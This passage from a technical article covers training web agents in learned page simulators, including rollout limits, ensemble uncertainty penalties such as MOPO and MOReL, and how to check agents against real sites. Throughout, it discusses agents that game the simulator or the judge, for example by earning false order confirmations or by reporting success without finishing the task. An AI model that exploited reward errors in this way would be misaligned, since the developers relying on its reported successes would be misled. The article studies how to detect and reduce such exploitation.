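If every local mismatch counts as an error, these figures imply an error in about 6% of all steps. If errors are independent, 28% of five-step rollouts and 48% of ten-step rollouts would contain at least one. A limit of around five steps is plausible on these numbers.

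The rates in training are probably higher, because the test used expert sessions and gave the simulator a correct page at every step. During training, the agent takes actions that experts wouldn't, and the simulator builds on pages it generated itself.

These figures are averages, so they also don't show how many errors favour the agent. A refused order usually returns the same form with an error message, which counts as a local change, so a simulator could have a 97% match rate and still get every refusal wrong.

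### Noise or exploitation?

Ding and colleagues blame hallucinated pages and compounding errors for the decline beyond five steps. Such errors may be noise, which makes success partly random and teaches the agent little, or they may consistently reward certain bad actions, which the agent then learns to take. Ding and colleagues published only real success rates, which can fall in both cases, so their results don't distinguish between the two.

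The agents trained purely in simulation ended below the supervised baseline, which is weak evidence of exploitation. Weak feedback alone might be expected to leave an agent roughly where it started, but a long series of random updates can also damage an agent that already works.

The most direct test is to do separate training runs with limits of 1, 5 and 10 steps, and to score the agent in both the simulator and WebArena throughout each run. Hashmi and colleagues did this for a single limit of 12 actions. If the gap between the two scores widened with training, that would point to exploitation. If noise were the problem, neither score would rise much.

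The experiment by Sims and colleagues suggests a second test, in which a developer replaces the simulator with WebArena itself and keeps the rollout lengths, starting pages and share of expert data the same. The software would reach an intermediate starting page by replaying the recorded actions that led to it. If success still peaked at five steps, simulator errors couldn't be the reason. If success kept rising with length, simulator errors probably would be the reason, and a third run could show which kind. In that run, the developer would train on real pages but flip verdicts at random, as often as the simulator had produced wrong ones. If this did as much damage as the simulator had, noise would be enough to explain the decline.

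### What the expert sessions contribute

Ding and colleagues describe the real sessions as a regularizer that keeps training stable and corrects the simulator's biases. The sessions may also help as demonstrations, because an expert session shows the agent a complete solution, which training reinforces whether or not the simulator is accurate.

Expert sessions can also reduce how strongly training reinforces false successes. Suppose a group has eight simulated rollouts, with two false successes that each get a reward of 1 and six failures that get 0. The average reward is 0.25, so each false success scores 0.75 above it. If four expert sessions with a reward of 1 replace half the group, leaving one false success and three failures, the average rises to 0.625 and the false success scores only 0.375 above it. Training still reinforces the false success, but half as strongly before any rescaling,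 and it reinforces each expert session by the same amount.

Demonstrations alone probably don't explain the result, because the run with the untrained simulator followed the same training procedure and scored 10 points lower on WebArena. The quality of the simulator must therefore have mattered, although the untrained simulator may also have made the agent worse in ways that the demonstrations only partly corrected. Training on expert sessions alone, with the same algorithm and number of updates, would show how much the simulator adds.

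Even a large share of expert data leaves out some failures the agent needs to see. Experts fill in the address, so their sessions show that filling it in works but not that skipping it fails. If the simulator rewards both, the agent has no reason to prefer filling it in. Only a real attempt without the address, which the shop refuses and which earns a reward of 0, contradicts the simulator.

### Choosing the length, the starting pages and the data

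The best limit depends on the simulator and the task, so the four to five steps found by Ding and colleagues are a starting point for experiments. Li and colleagues' survey cites a study in which a language model's predictions of computer use helped with planning only up to about three steps ahead. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, however, the computer assistant's gains described earlier came from simulated sessions of up to 50 turns. That simulator received a description of each task's initial state, including installed applications and file contents.

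A developer can estimate a sensible limit by repeating the agent's simulated actions on a working copy of the site and noting the step at which the simulator and the copy first differ in a way that matters for the task. If most rollouts are still correct after four steps and few are after eight, the limit should be between four and eight. The developer should base the final choice on real success rates, because the simulated rate may be highest at the length that is easiest to exploit. The safe horizon gives no usable number here because it depends on the worst error anywhere in the simulator.

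Some rollouts should start from pages that the agent itself has reached. Expert recordings contain few of the half-broken forms, wrong turns and error messages on which a weak agent spends much of its time. Janner and colleagues avoided this problem because their starting states came from the agent's own real experience. When a rollout starts in the middle of a task, the simulator also needs the earlier steps or a summary of them, or it will lack information such as what the agent has already put in the basket.

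The only available figure for how much real data to use with web agents is the 40% to 50% from *DynaWeb*, which applies to expert sessions. Fröhlich and colleagues left real steps out of their modified version because mixing them in hadn't consistently helped their robots. A developer could start with half real data. Part of that half could be the agent's own attempts on a working copy of the site, including failures, with rewards from a program that checks the outcome.

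### What a short limit costs

A short limit works badly on long tasks if the only reward comes at the end. Suppose a task takes 12 actions and rollouts stop after five. The agent can finish only if it starts from the page reached after the seventh recorded action, or from a later one. From the seven earlier pages, every attempt that doesn't exploit a model error runs out of steps and scores 0.

If another attempt reaches a false confirmation within five steps, it is the only success in its group and receives all the reinforcement. When rollouts start from these early pages, a short limit makes exploiting the simulator the only way to earn a reward, unless a shorter legitimate route exists.

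*DynaWeb*'s results are consistent with the idea that limiting rollout length hurts performance on long tasks, though they don't prove it. The agent trailed the best competing methods on the arXiv and GitHub websites, where Ding and colleagues say tasks need longer planning. On GitHub it scored 11.2%, compared with 14.1% for the agent it started from, but with roughly 40 tasks per website, that is a difference of about one task.

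In robotics, *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) found that longer simulated rollouts produced better policies across the range of lengths it tested. The paper suggests this is because longer rollouts reach success from earlier starting points, so more of them end with an informative reward.

One remedy for web agents is to start rollouts near the end of the task and move the starting page back as the agent improves, raising the limit on rollout length only as far as replays on the real site support. Another is to divide a long task into stages, such as choosing the shoes, filling in the form and placing the order, and to reward each stage separately. A program can check whether the address field contains the right text without relying on a simulated confirmation page. Each stage needs its own reliable check, because an agent can exploit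 a faulty one at step five of a rollout as easily as at step twelve.

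## Penalising actions where the simulator is uncertain

A limit on rollout length cuts off reliable and unreliable steps alike. An uncertainty penalty is more selective because it lowers the reward only where there are signs that the simulator is wrong. The usual sign is disagreement within an ensemble, a set of simulators trained separately to predict the same environment. Researchers developed the main methods between 2018 and 2020 on simulated robots. These methods don't protect an agent from errors that all the simulators share.

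### Lack of data and randomness

A simulator can be uncertain about the next page for two reasons. Some outcomes are random. For example, the last pair of shoes may sell out while the customer types an address, and no amount of data would let the simulator predict when. Other outcomes follow fixed rules, but the recordings hold too few examples for the simulator to learn those rules. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) calls the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. Only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to distrust the simulator, and it shrinks with more data.

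The two are easy to confuse. Suppose a developer asks five simulators whether an order will go through. For a popular shoe that sells out in one case out of five, every simulator confirms the order 80% of the time. For an order without an address, four simulators always confirm and one always refuses. If the developer pools the pages, 80% are confirmations in both cases, and the variance is 0.16 in both. What separates the cases is where the variance comes from:

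total variance = average variance within each simulator + variance between the simulators' averages

For the popular shoe, all of the variance is within each simulator and their predictions are correct, while for the missing address, all of it is between simulators, so at least one is wrong. Penalising the total variance would discourage the agent from buying popular shoes. Penalising only the variance between simulators avoids this, but measuring it requires running each simulator several times on the same action.

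A single simulator's own confidence is a poor basis for the penalty. Chua and colleagues trained neural networks that predicted a range of next states instead of a single one. They warn that the width of that range takes arbitrary values for inputs unlike the training data. Exploiting the simulator's errors leads agents to such inputs.

### Training an ensemble

The members of an ensemble usually learn from the same recordings. Kurutach and colleagues gave each network different random starting weights and showed it the data in a different order. Chua and colleagues also gave each of their five networks its own dataset, made by drawing steps at random from the recordings, with repeats, until it was as large as the original.

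Such a draw leaves out about 37% of the recorded steps, which helps to expose rare events. Suppose the recordings contain a single refused order. Each simulator's dataset has a 63% chance of including it, so there is an 89% chance that some of the five datasets include it and others don't. If one example is enough to learn from, the simulators will then probably disagree about the next empty address. If the recordings contain no refusals, redrawing them can't add any, and the simulators will disagree only if they happen to generalise differently.

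### Sampling, voting and the worst case

At each step of a rollout, Kurutach and colleagues drew one model at random from their ensemble to predict the next state, so a policy that exploited one model's errors could fail at the next step under another. After every five updates, they checked the policy in each model separately. Training continued as long as the policy had improved in more than 70% of the models, with some tolerance for temporary dips. When training stopped, they collected new real data, refitted all the models and started again.

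When a single model replaced the ensemble, a swimming robot's predicted performance rose during policy training while its real performance fell. Results improved as the ensemble grew from 5 models to 10 and 20, most clearly on the harder tasks. Overfitting still occurred when each step used the average or median of the members' predictions, or when the same member was used for a whole rollout. An average of five models acts as a single model with fixed errors, which a policy can learn to exploit.

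The drawback was computing time. The experiment with a four-legged robot took about 110 hours on one graphics processor. Training the ensemble took most of the time across the experiments, although each network had only two hidden layers.

A stricter method trains the agent against the worst member. Foffano (2022), in *REAL Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis, set this up as a game between two players:

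max over π of min over ξ of V(π, ξ)

The policy π chooses the actions, and an adversary ξ chooses which member of the ensemble predicts each next state. The adversary learns to pick the member that most reduces the agent's return. Foffano tested this with three learned models on three small problems (crossing a frozen lake, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole) and found the resulting policies more robust than ones trained as if the learned model were correct. If the adversary sometimes picks a member at random, the method becomes more like the random sampling of Kurutach and colleagues.

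### The checkout example with five simulators

Suppose a developer trains five simulators of the shoe shop and estimates the success rate of both policies in each. One simulator has partly learned that an order needs an address.

| Policy | Sim 1 | Sim 2 | Sim 3 | Sim 4 | Sim 5 | Average | Standard deviation | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.140 | 0.10 |
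| Careful | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.013 | 0.80 |

When each rollout uses a randomly drawn simulator, the hurried policy averages 0.88, so training still favours it. The 70% rule also fails, because switching from the careful to the hurried policy looks like an improvement in four of the five simulators. Worst-case training correctly favours the careful policy, whose lowest score is 0.78, compared with 0.60 for the hurried policy.

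An uncertainty penalty subtracts a multiple λ of the standard deviation from the average:

score = average − λ × standard deviation

| λ | Hurried | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

The hurried policy's average score is 0.08 higher and its standard deviation is 0.127 higher, so the ranking reverses once λ exceeds 0.08 / 0.127, or about 0.63. Even with λ = 1, the hurried policy scores 0.74, although it succeeds only 10% of the time in the real shop. Lowering its score to 0.10 would require a λ of about 5.6. A penalty can therefore rank policies correctly without giving a safe estimate of how well they will perform.

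If the fifth simulator also gives the hurried policy 0.95, that policy's scores have a standard deviation of zero and no value of λ helps. A larger λ makes matters slightly worse, because the careful policy is still penalised for the small differences among its scores. In general, a simulator's error has a part shared by the whole ensemble and a part of its own, and disagreement between simulators reveals only the second part.

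Adding simulators to the ensemble helps only if their errors are independent. If each simulator has a 20% chance of having learned the address rule, the chance that none has learned it is 33% with five independent simulators and 11% with ten. But if they failed to learn the rule because the recordings contain no refused orders, a hundred simulators may be no better than one.

### The penalised reward in MOPO

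In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) turned the penalty into a general method with a guarantee. They considered an agent that, like one in a frozen web simulator, learns only from a fixed set of recordings.

Their starting point is an exact formula for the gap between a policy's simulated and real value. At each simulated step, compare the next state the simulator predicts with the one that would really follow, and ask how much more the policy could earn in reality from the predicted state. The gap is the discounted sum of these differences. Now suppose there is an estimate u(s, a) that is never smaller than the simulator's error for action a in state s. The penalised reward is

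r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

If λ is large enough that the penalty for a prediction error is at least the largest loss of reward the error could cause, a policy's total penalised reward in the simulator can't exceed its real value. For a web task with a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end, λ needs to be about 1 when u measures the probability the simulator gives to wrong pages.

Training on r̃ then produces a policy π̂ that satisfies

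J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λ·ε(π) for every policy π

Here ε(π) is the total of u along π's simulated rollouts. If the careful policy's total is 0.02 and λ is 1, training to the optimum yields a policy that succeeds at least 76% of the time in the real shop, however badly the simulator handles empty addresses. The bound holds because the trained policy's real value is at least its penalised value, which is at least the careful policy's penalised value. The careful policy's penalised value is within 2λ·ε of its real value.

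The guarantee depends on u being large enough everywhere, and no one knows how to compute such a u for a learned model. Yu and colleagues set u to the widest range of next states that any network in the ensemble predicted, and they acknowledge that this estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees". It relies on the networks' own confidence, which Chua and colleagues had warned about. The estimate still worked well on two tasks that required behaviour missing from the recordings. A running robot had to learn to jump, and a four-legged robot recorded running straight ahead had to run at a 30-degree angle.

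| Penalty based on | Jumping | Running at an angle |
|---|---|---|
| Widest predicted range (MOPO) | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Disagreement among members | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| True prediction error | 3,819 | not available |
| No penalty | −981 | 19 |
| Best run in the recordings | 1,809 | 2,312 |

The size of the penalty's benefit on the jumping task is uncertain, because results without a penalty varied enormously between runs and Model-Based Policy Optimization, which also has no penalty, scored 2,971. The benefit is clear for running at an angle, where Model-Based Policy Optimization scored only 14. On an ordinary running task with varied recordings, the penalty made almost no difference (6,406 with it and 6,409 without). MOPO beat Model-Based Policy Optimization in 11 of 12 standard combinations of robot and recordings.

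The penalty allows careful extrapolation, but it can't make up for missing knowledge. When the four-legged robot had to run at 60 degrees, MOPO scored less than half as much as the best recorded run, and at 90 degrees its average score was negative.

### The halt state in MOReL

Also in 2020, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, proposed a firmer rule. They divide all pairs of state and action into known ones, where the model's error is certain to be at most α, and unknown ones. An unknown action ends normal life in the simulation and sends the agent to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave:

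- **Next state:** HALT, if the action is unknown or the agent is already in HALT. Otherwise, the state that the learned model predicts.
- **Reward:** −κ at every step in HALT. Otherwise, the ordinary reward.

With rewards between −1 and 1, κ = 1 and correct starting states, a policy's value in this pessimistic model satisfies

J_pessimistic(π) ≤ J(π) + 2γα / (1 − γ)²

If the discount γ is 0.9, the error α is 0.01 and the highest possible value is 10, a policy's pessimistic value can exceed its real value by at most 1.8. This bound holds for every policy, including those that training finds by searching for errors.

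The pessimistic value can also be much too low, especially if the policy takes an unknown action early. With the same discount, halting after 10 steps can lower the value by about 7 points, and halting after 30 steps by less than 1. The best policy therefore still scores well only if it avoids unknown actions for a long time.

In practice, nobody can certify that the simulator's error is at most α. Kidambi and colleagues instead trained four networks and called an action unknown when the largest distance between any two of their predictions passed a threshold. If all four networks make a similar error, the action counts as known, and the guarantee doesn't cover that case.

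Their method gave the best result in 12 of 20 combinations of robot and recordings, while the best earlier method led in 5. In the pessimistic model, simulated values stayed close to real ones throughout training. Training without a safeguard worked at first, but on three of the four robots performance could deteriorate quickly after a few hundred updates, as in the study of simulated customers.

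Yu and colleagues point out that their softer rule lets the agent take a few risky steps and return to familiar ground, whereas halting ends the attempt at once.

The right value for the halt reward depends on the task. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the rollout with a reward of zero instead of a large negative one, and shows that this is equivalent to planning with a halt state. Zero is a sensible default for a web agent that earns 1 for success and 0 otherwise, because halting counts as failure. If the reward also penalises each step, zero is too high, because an agent could avoid further penalties by deliberately entering a region where the simulators disagree.

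### What later studies found

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) tested whether these signs of uncertainty point to the errors that a policy exploits. They trained policies in learned models without any penalty and chose the five whose predicted return most exceeded their real return. They then replayed these policies' simulated steps in the true environment and compared the actual error at each step with the value of each uncertainty measure.

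The standard deviation of the ensemble reached a rank correlation of 0.79 on a hopping robot and 0.61 on a running robot, where 1 means a perfect match in order. The measures used in MOPO and MOReL came close behind. Two others, based on comparing the members' probabilities, reached at most 0.04 on the running robot. On ordinary recordings from other policies, the best measure scored 0.82 for the running robot. The signal was thus weaker on the steps that matter, those produced by an exploiting policy.

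Lu and colleagues also found that uncertainty tracked the model's actual error better than it tracked distance from the recordings. A model may be accurate in situations the recordings don't cover, and a good uncertainty measure will let the agent explore them. They also found that much longer rollouts usually improved performance when combined with a larger penalty, which complicates the advice to keep rollouts short. For web agents, a working penalty might therefore recover some of the performance lost to a short limit on long tasks.

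Later work applied this approach to more realistic robots. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with a widely used training algorithm and penalises only uncertainty from lack of data. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) reproduced this setup in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, a study of a four-legged robot. They compared the policy's reward in the learned model with its reward in a physics simulator. Without a penalty, the policy visited more uncertain states. As the penalty grew, the policy earned less reward in the learned model, and the gap between the two rewards shrank.

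A developer should judge the penalty by the agent's real success, because a smaller gap between simulated and real success doesn't prove that the agent is better. Suppose a strong penalty cuts a web agent's simulated success from 90% to 55% and its real success from 60% to 50%. The gap falls from 30 points to 5, but the agent has become worse. A penalty so strong that the agent does nothing would close the gap completely.

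In their main experiment, Zymla and colleagues used uncertainty to decide how far ahead the learned model should predict while it was being fitted, which cut the computation by 72% at the same accuracy. A control run that used the same sequence of prediction lengths but ignored the uncertainty at each moment was equally accurate, so the benefit came from the schedule of moving from short predictions to long ones. A web developer can run a similar control by subtracting the same penalties from randomly chosen attempts. If the agent does just as well, the simulators' disagreement carried no useful information.

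Uncertainty can also be estimated without a full ensemble. *Puzzle it Out* (Sijia Li, Xinran Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of teams of agents, compares two ways of predicting the same next state within one model, which requires only one extra component. The method leaves the reward unchanged and samples uncertain simulated steps less often for training. It beat eight other methods in the paper's tests across eight scenarios. Leaving out an uncertain step is gentler than penalising it, because the agent learns neither to repeat the action nor to avoid it.

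### Measuring disagreement between web pages

Neither Hashmi and colleagues nor Ding and colleagues tested such a penalty on their web agents, since both trained against one simulator with a reward of 1 or 0. The robot methods would also need adjusting for web agents. A robot's state is a list of numbers, so subtracting one prediction from another measures how far apart they are. But two correct predictions of the same web page can differ in almost every word, so differences in wording don't reliably show that the simulator is uncertain.

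Suppose five simulators respond to an order submitted without an address. Four return confirmation pages, each with a different order number and thank-you message, and the fifth returns the form with an error. All five pages differ word for word, but so would five correct versions of a product page, so comparing the wording can't distinguish a serious conflict from a harmless one.

A better procedure compares only the facts that matter to the task:

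1. List the relevant fields, such as whether the shop accepted the order, what the basket contains, the total, the delivery address and any error message.
2. Give every simulator the same session and the same action.
3. Extract the fields from each page with a program, or with a small language model where the layout varies.
4. Compare the values field by field. For the empty address, "accepted" is 1 in four pages and 0 in one, with a standard deviation of 0.4. For the product page, the fields all match and the disagreement is zero.

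The list has to include facts that matter only later. If it leaves out the basket, the simulators can disagree about the shoes and the agent won't be penalised until the checkout.

### Four ways to estimate the uncertainty

A developer can get these comparisons from one simulator or several, but the two options need very different amounts of compute. The table is for a rollout of 12 pages, with five predictions per page.

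| Method | Extra cost per rollout | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sample one simulator repeatedly | 48 more pages | Errors the simulator makes consistently |
| Compare simulators built on different base models | 48 more pages, and four more simulators to train and run | Errors that all the models share |
| Read the simulator's token probabilities | Almost none, if the developer has access to them | Errors the simulator makes confidently |
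| Have a verifier check each page | 12 readings of the session and the new page | Errors that the verifier also accepts |

**Repeated sampling** is the easiest method to set up. It measures how much one simulator's answers vary, so it can't distinguish a lack of data from real randomness, and it can't detect a mistake the simulator makes consistently. If the simulator wrongly confirms an order with no address 95% of the time, five samples will all be confirmations 77% of the time.

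**Using several base models** comes closest to the original ensembles. Fine-tuning one base model several times on different samples of the recordings takes less compute. Zymla and colleagues did something similar with five small output networks on top of one shared network. Members that share more of their network take less compute to run but are likely to have more errors in common.

**Token probabilities** are the probabilities that a language model assigns to each piece of text it writes. Averaged over a whole page, they mostly reflect uncertainty about wording. They become useful if the simulator first writes a short fixed field, such as "order accepted: yes", because the probability of "yes" is then a direct estimate of how likely the order is to be accepted, though it reflects only that model's own confidence.

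**A verifier** is a model or program that checks whether the new page follows from the session. Unlike the other three, it can use information that the simulators lack. For example, a program that checks that the required address field is filled in will catch the false confirmation even if every simulator makes the same error. If the verifier is another language model reading the same text, it may also accept the false confirmation.

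Much of the extra computation is avoidable. A failed attempt gets no reward, so the extra simulators need to check only attempts that the judge has passed. If half the attempts pass, that halves the extra computation. Checking only important steps, such as placing an order, saves more. With one order per rollout, the 48 extra pages become 4. But an agent may find an exploit in a step that nobody considered important, so the developer should also check some of the other steps at random.

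### Why language models share errors

Separately trained simulators are often trained on data with the same gaps. WebWorld's three sizes could serve as an ensemble, but all three learned from recordings that contain few refused orders. Adding the simulator from *DynaWeb* might not help much, because *DynaWeb* also removed recordings with invalid actions. Failed clicks are a nuisance to anyone cleaning data, so independent groups are likely to delete the same kind of example.

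Different models can also fail in the same way, as several did in *EnvSimBench* when they left out side effects. When most members of an ensemble make the same mistake, a majority vote will confirm it, and their disagreement may be small.

Training makes this worse. An agent penalised for disagreement between simulators will move toward actions on which their predictions agree, whether or not those predictions are right. The measured disagreement can therefore fall steadily during training while the agent settles on an error the simulators share, so the fall isn't evidence of safety.

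An ensemble of simulators also does not correct a faulty judge. If all five write the correct page and one judge misreads the total on each of them, the five verdicts agree. Checking the judge requires a second judge or a program that computes the total.

Disagreement between simulators cannot reveal an error they all share, so the variety of simulators matters more than how many there are. In the checkout example, a single simulator that had partly learned the address rule was enough to reverse the ranking. A developer with a budget for three simulators might do better to train one on ordinary browsing sessions and another on sessions full of refused actions, and to write the third as program code for the few rules that decide success.

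### Applying the penalty to a reward of 0 or 1

In the theory, the penalty is summed over every step. For web tasks this can favour the wrong policy. Suppose harmless differences between pages add a penalty of 0.03 per step. A careful order with eight steps is then penalised by 0.24 and a hurried one with four steps by 0.12, so the penalty favours haste. An agent with a low success rate would do best to give up at once. Since a web task gives only one reward, a more suitable penalty is the largest disagreement at any step of the rollout, capped at 1.

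The way training compares attempts creates another difficulty. Suppose the agent attempts a task eight times, and the penalty on a hurried success is 0.4, which is the disagreement from the empty-address order multiplied by λ = 1.

| Group of eight attempts | Hurried success compared with the group average, no penalty | With a penalty of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 careful successes, 2 hurried successes, 2 failures | +0.25 | −0.05 |
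| 2 hurried successes, 6 failures | +0.75 | +0.45 |

When careful successes are present, the penalty makes training slightly discourage the hurried attempts instead of reinforcing them. When the hurried attempts are the only successes, training still reinforces them. Some training recipes also divide each score by the spread of the group's scores. The penalty then has no effect in the lower row, because scores of 0.6 and 0 rescale to the same values as scores of 1 and 0.

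A halt rule avoids this problem by turning any attempt with a serious disagreement into a failure with a reward of 0. All eight attempts on the lower row then score the same, so the agent learns nothing from them. A developer could combine the two rules by halting on conflicts over facts that decide success, such as whether the order went through, and applying a mild penalty to other conflicts.

### Over-caution and the choice of penalty

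Disagreement is high wherever data are scarce, and the agent may need the actions that have little data. WebWorld's recordings, for example, contain little about the last steps of an order. An ensemble trained on them would probably disagree most about paying, which every successful purchase requires.

Suppose the five simulators disagree about payment and now score the careful policy at 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.60. Its average is still 0.80, but its standard deviation is 0.12, almost as large as the hurried policy's 0.14. Suppose also that a third policy puts the shoes in the basket, stops and reports success, and that the judge passes it 30% of the time in every simulator. The hurried policy scores highest when λ is below about 4.1, and the third policy scores highest above that. The careful policy never comes first, so no choice of λ gives a good agent. More data on payment would help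 by reducing the disagreement about the careful policy.

Robots show the same tendency. In one of the 12 settings Yu and colleagues tested, the recordings of a hopping robot included expert behaviour. Imitating the recordings scored 112, where 100 is expert level, while Model-Based Policy Optimization scored 56 without a penalty and MOPO scored 24. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) observes that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the recordings contain it. Pessimism does not always have this effect, since MOReL scored 109 on the same robot and recordings.

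The penalty strength, λ, thus has to suit the task, and the theory doesn't determine its value. Yu and colleagues tuned it, mostly trying values of 1 and 5 with rollouts of one or five steps, and kept the combination with the best final performance in the actual test environment. Choosing λ therefore required real experience, even though training the agent did not. For a web agent, this means reserving some tasks on a working copy of the site for choosing λ, and other tasks for the final test.

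A developer can narrow the choice before training by measuring how often the ensemble raises an alarm on the recorded steps from the audit. In that audit, simulator A accepted 90 of 100 invalid orders. Suppose a halt rule catches 70 of those 90 false acceptances but also mistakenly stops 5% of ordinary steps. Eight ordinary steps then pass without a false alarm 66% of the time, so the careful policy's simulated success rate falls from 74% to 49%, while the hurried policy's falls from 87% to about 17%. The rule correctly ranks the careful policy above the hurried one, but it removes a third of the careful policy's successes. If it stopped 20% of ordinary steps, the careful policy would succeed only 12% of the time in the simulator, and the agent would have little to learn from.

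Lu and colleagues' test is worth repeating with a web agent, because the recorded steps may not contain the errors that the agent finds during training. The developer briefly trains an agent without a penalty, collects attempts that pass in the simulator but fail on a copy of the site, and finds the step where each simulation went wrong. If the simulators in the ensemble disagree no more at those steps than at correct ones, a larger λ won't help, and the ensemble needs simulators that have learned something different.

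## Checking the agent in a real environment and correcting the simulator

Short rollouts, real data and uncertainty penalties all leave some simulator errors in place, so a developer has to run the agent on real software to learn whether training has helped. The developer can also record how real sites respond to the current agent and retrain the simulator on those records. Retraining can remove the errors the agent has been exploiting, but the agent may then find others.

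### Setting up the check

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, define a policy's sim-to-real gap as its score in simulation minus its score in reality on the same metric. They attribute the gap to differences in four things: what the agent observes, how its actions take effect, how the environment responds, and what earns a reward. A developer can track the gap during training as follows:

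1. Choose a fixed set of tasks on working copies of websites that can be reset after each attempt, and keep these tasks out of training.
2. Write a program for each task that inspects the final state. For a shoe order, it would check that the database holds one order with the right shoes, size and address, and that nothing else has changed.
3. Save a checkpoint (a copy of the agent) before training and at regular intervals during it.
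4. Run every checkpoint on every task in both settings, with the same starting pages, action limit and rules for interpreting commands.
5. Have the training judge grade the real attempts too, so that a difference between graders doesn't pass for a difference between environments.
6. Decide before training which results will lead to a stop, a return to an earlier checkpoint or a retrained simulator.

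*PrimeSim* uses the same design for a robot policy. The researchers measured the policy's success in both the learned simulator and the reference simulator, before and after 200 training updates. They ran their fixed policies from the same 300 starting positions in each simulator.

The checking program also needs to be tested. Every task in Hashmi and colleagues' set comes with a reference solution of four to nine actions. Replaying that solution in the browser would show whether the task is solvable and whether the program accepts a correct answer. This would settle the doubt about the cheapest-item tasks, on which no agent achieved a strict success.

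The interval between checks should be shorter than the time it takes an agent to go wrong. Zeng and colleagues trained a customer-service agent with a predictable customer, and its performance declined during training. Checks every 100 steps would have caught the decline, but checking only at the start and end might have shown only a modest gain.

### Reading the two success rates

| Simulated success | Real success | Likely meaning |
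|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The agent is learning skills that transfer, perhaps along with some tricks |
| Rises | Flat | The agent is learning to exploit the simulator or the judge |
| Rises | Falls | Exploitation is replacing skills the agent had before |
| Flat | Rises | The simulator is lenient and hides real progress |
| Flat | Flat | Training has no useful signal, or the tasks are far too easy or too hard |
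| Falls | Falls | Training itself has become unstable |

The clearest sign of exploitation is simulated success that keeps rising while real success stays flat or falls. The opposite happened with Hashmi and colleagues' web agent, whose success rate stayed nearly flat in simulation but rose in the real environment.

A developer could use these rules:

- **Continue** while real success rises, whatever the simulated rate does.
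- **Pause** if simulated success has risen by 10 points over two checks and real success has not risen.
- **Roll back** to the best earlier checkpoint if real success falls and a second run of the same checkpoint confirms the fall.
- **Retrain the simulator** if wrong pages caused most of the simulator-only successes. If wrong verdicts caused them, repair the judge.

The last rule requires finding the cause of each success that occurs only in the simulator. The developer first replays the simulated actions on the working copy. If the copy rejects a command that the simulator accepted, the action rules differ. If the copy accepts the commands but responds differently, for example by refusing the order, the simulator's page was wrong. If the pages match but the checking program fails the result, the judge was wrong. If the replay succeeds, the agent found a valid solution in the simulator but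 acted differently on the real pages, either by chance or because those pages look different.

### How many tasks the check needs

The standard error of a success rate p measured over n independent attempts is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 44% success on 150 tasks, it is about 4 points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 36% and 52%.

Comparing two agents takes more attempts. Suppose one succeeds 45% of the time and the other 55%. A test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real difference 80% of the time needs

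n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.10² ≈ 390

attempts for each agent. Detecting a 5-point difference takes nearly 1,600.

Testing an agent on a new task gives more information than repeating an old one. In Hashmi and colleagues' simulator, the untrained agent solved 95 of the 150 tasks in all three attempts and 22 in none, so most repeats gave the same result as the first attempt. Judging by those counts, the 450 attempts give about as much evidence about other tasks of the same kind as 200 independent attempts would. Tasks that are close variants of each other reduce the amount of evidence further.

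Attempts within a run may also share random numbers. Hashmi and colleagues ran each agent in the browser with random seeds 0, 1 and 2, and all four agents had the fewest strict successes with seed 1. The runs after round 1 differed by up to 25 successes, although with independent attempts a run would typically be within about 6 of the average. If each run used a single seed throughout, similar tasks may have failed together. Giving every attempt its own seed avoids this.

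Running both agents on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the old agent solves 60 of 150 tasks and the new one solves 75. On separate sets of tasks, the 10-point gain would have a standard error of 5.7 points and could easily be due to chance. Now suppose both agents ran on the same tasks, and the new one solved 20 that the old one failed and failed 5 that the old one solved. If the agents were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur about 0.4% of the time.

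The benefit depends on how often the two agents get different results:

| Share of tasks with different results | Tasks needed to detect a 10-point difference |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 390 |
| 30% | about 230 |
| 20% | about 155 |

An agent can change a lot in training without improving much. Each of the first three rounds in Hashmi and colleagues' study improved the simulated results on 23 to 28 tasks and worsened them on 19 to 21. A split of 28 to 19 would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

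A change in the gap is harder to measure than a change in either rate because it combines four measurements. If each has a standard error of 4 points and they are independent, the change has a standard error of 8 points, so the gap would have to widen by about 16 points before the developer could be confident that the change was real. Using the same tasks throughout lowers the standard error. Simulated attempts take few resources, so the developer can also repeat each task many times in the simulator to remove most of the noise from the simulated rates.

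### Why repeated selection wears out the test set

If a developer tests 20 checkpoints on the same 150 tasks and keeps the best, and every checkpoint has a true success rate of 44% with independent errors, the best one will score about 52%. A rule with a 5% false-alarm rate, applied at 20 independent checks, would raise at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Checkpoints from one training run resemble one another, so both figures are probably too high for a real run. The best score would still tend to overstate the true success rate, and repeated checks would still raise the chance of a false alarm.

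The problem grows if the developer also uses these 150 tasks to choose the rollout length, the penalty strength and the amount of real data. This selects settings that happen to suit these tasks, so the whole setup is fitted to them even if the agent never trained on them, much as training fits a policy to a simulator.

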